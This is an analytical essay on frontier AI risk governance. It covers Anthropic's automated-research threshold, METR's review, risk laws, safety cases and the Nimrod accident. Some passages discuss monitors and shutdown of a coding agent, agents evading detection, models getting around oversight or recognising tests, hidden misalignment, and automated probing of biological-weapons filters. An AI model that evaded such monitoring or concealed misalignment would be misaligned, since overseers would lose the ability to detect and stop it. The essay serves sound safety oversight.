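In November 2026 Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI to improve at double the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the change. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a standard measure of progress normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

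METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, as Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The uncertainty range was about 1.3 to 3 times, so METR could not tell from the data alone whether the pace had doubled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

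Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the system card for Anthropic's newest model, dated the day before the investor statement, said the model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the system card was about a single model and the investor statement was about the company's research. The investor statement was more important, and someone who read only the system card would have missed it.

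Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this made checking harder but said, reasonably, that publishing the details could show other companies how to go faster. Under the policy, meeting the threshold does have one firm consequence: an external reviewer must see a nearly complete version of any risk report that Anthropic heavily redacts for the public.

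On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei also wants laws that would block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes another of his proposals, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Imposing a waiting period doesn't require knowing the probability of catastrophe, but the wait achieves little unless the developer uses it to find and fix problems.

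### What "low" means

Anthropic gives its overall judgement of risk in words. It rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in its system card for Claude Opus 5 and "low" in the card for Opus 5.5. The change shows that Anthropic became more worried, but not whether it thinks the risk rose from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 or from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Climate scientists also describe likelihood in words, but they attach a range of probabilities to each phrase.

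In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is a reason not to concentrate on a single number, and it is close to Leveson's view of safety as a matter of control. But Amodei also writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and anyone deciding whether to allow a model still has to ask how small they would be and how he knows.

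A developer could keep using words like "low" but define them with numbers, such as a probability below 1 in 10,000 a year, and acknowledge that its judgement might be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Outsiders could then dispute the judgement and notice if the definition changed from one model to the next.

### What the laws ask for

The main laws on frontier AI do not set a maximum probability of catastrophe. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must define tiers of risk in advance, mainly by what a model can do, and justify how they decide whether the risk is acceptable. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may do so in words rather than numbers.

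California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they set thresholds and assess catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. HSE's criterion also starts at 50 people but sets a maximum frequency, whereas SB 53 lets developers decide how unlikely such an incident has to be.

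In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets both sets of requirements. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where the concern is that they might get around oversight.

Illinois has gone further than California by passing a law on audits. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a developer followed its own framework, but needs an outside standard to judge whether the framework is strict enough. Anthropic's policy has the same limitation, because its roughly annual third-party review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good.

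The state laws may not last in their present form. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law.

### How a safety case is built

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training continues. This would shift the burden of proof to developers. Under a capability threshold, a developer can usually continue if its tests find nothing alarming, but a safety case requires positive reasons to think that the model is safe.

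A safety case supports a claim with an argument and evidence. Suppose a company claims that its staff can stop a coding agent before it does irreversible damage. The argument is that a monitor will detect the problem, someone with authority will respond in time, and the stop command will work. The evidence might be tests of the monitor, timed drills and records of earlier shutdowns.

STPA helps identify what the argument needs to include. An analyst who asks how a stop command could come too late may find that nobody on the night shift has permission to give it, and the case then needs another claim about who is on duty. Probabilities are useful when there is data for a particular step. If the monitor misses 1 problem in 50, the response is too late 1 time in 20 and the command fails 1 time in 1,000, something goes wrong about 7 per cent of the time. Slow responses cause most of these failures,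 so the company should fix them first. The figure would not apply to an agent that was trying to avoid detection.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in a similar way about misalignment. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment which nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". It rates harm from such unnoticed misalignment as only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, so the argument relies heavily on that misalignment not existing.

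Anthropic has four reasons for thinking that it does not exist: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way Anthropic trained these models, and tests of how they behave. From each reason alone, Anthropic concludes that its existence is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and from all four together that it is "very unlikely". Combining evidence like this is legitimate if the reasons are independent but, as with the safety arguments for colliders, it adds much less if they share a weakness. A model's ability to recognise tests might undermine more than one of the reasons, and the report lists this ability among its limitations.

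Another claim is "Threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. This raises the old problem of completeness, which no test of the model can solve. An STPA by outsiders who had not seen Anthropic's list would be a useful check, because each important scenario they added would count against the claim.

### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing fourteen people. Fuel had most likely leaked around the time of mid-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. The Nimrod already had a safety case, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared for the Ministry of Defence. The Nimrod Review (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the people responsible for the safety case had missed their best chance to find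 the danger.

He found that most of them had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems handed over its work with about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and about 30 per cent "unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without checking it properly.

People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Leveson criticizes safety cases for this, and would rather have engineers try to show that a system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming them "risk cases" to change what people looked for. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the danger, and wanted the people who operated the equipment to help write them instead of leaving the work to contractors. Some engineers now record "defeaters", specific reasons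 why a claim might be false, and keep each one open until somebody has answered it.

Anthropic's policy contains some of this, since it commits the company to significant effort in investigating the case for risk. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that the company built to find ways past its own biological-weapons filters, and compared with the outsiders it pays to do the same. METR was also willing to disagree publicly about the early warning threshold, so it was a better check than QinetiQ had been.

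But Anthropic's argument from experience with earlier models resembles the argument that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Both records are real evidence, but they become weaker evidence as the system or its use changes. The Nimrod's designers had not originally planned for mid-air refuelling, and a new model may have abilities the earlier ones lacked. A reviewer who thinks Anthropic has relied too much on this record can say so publicly, but under the policy the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy still decide whether the argument is good enough. Amodei's proposed legislation would let a regulator overrule them.
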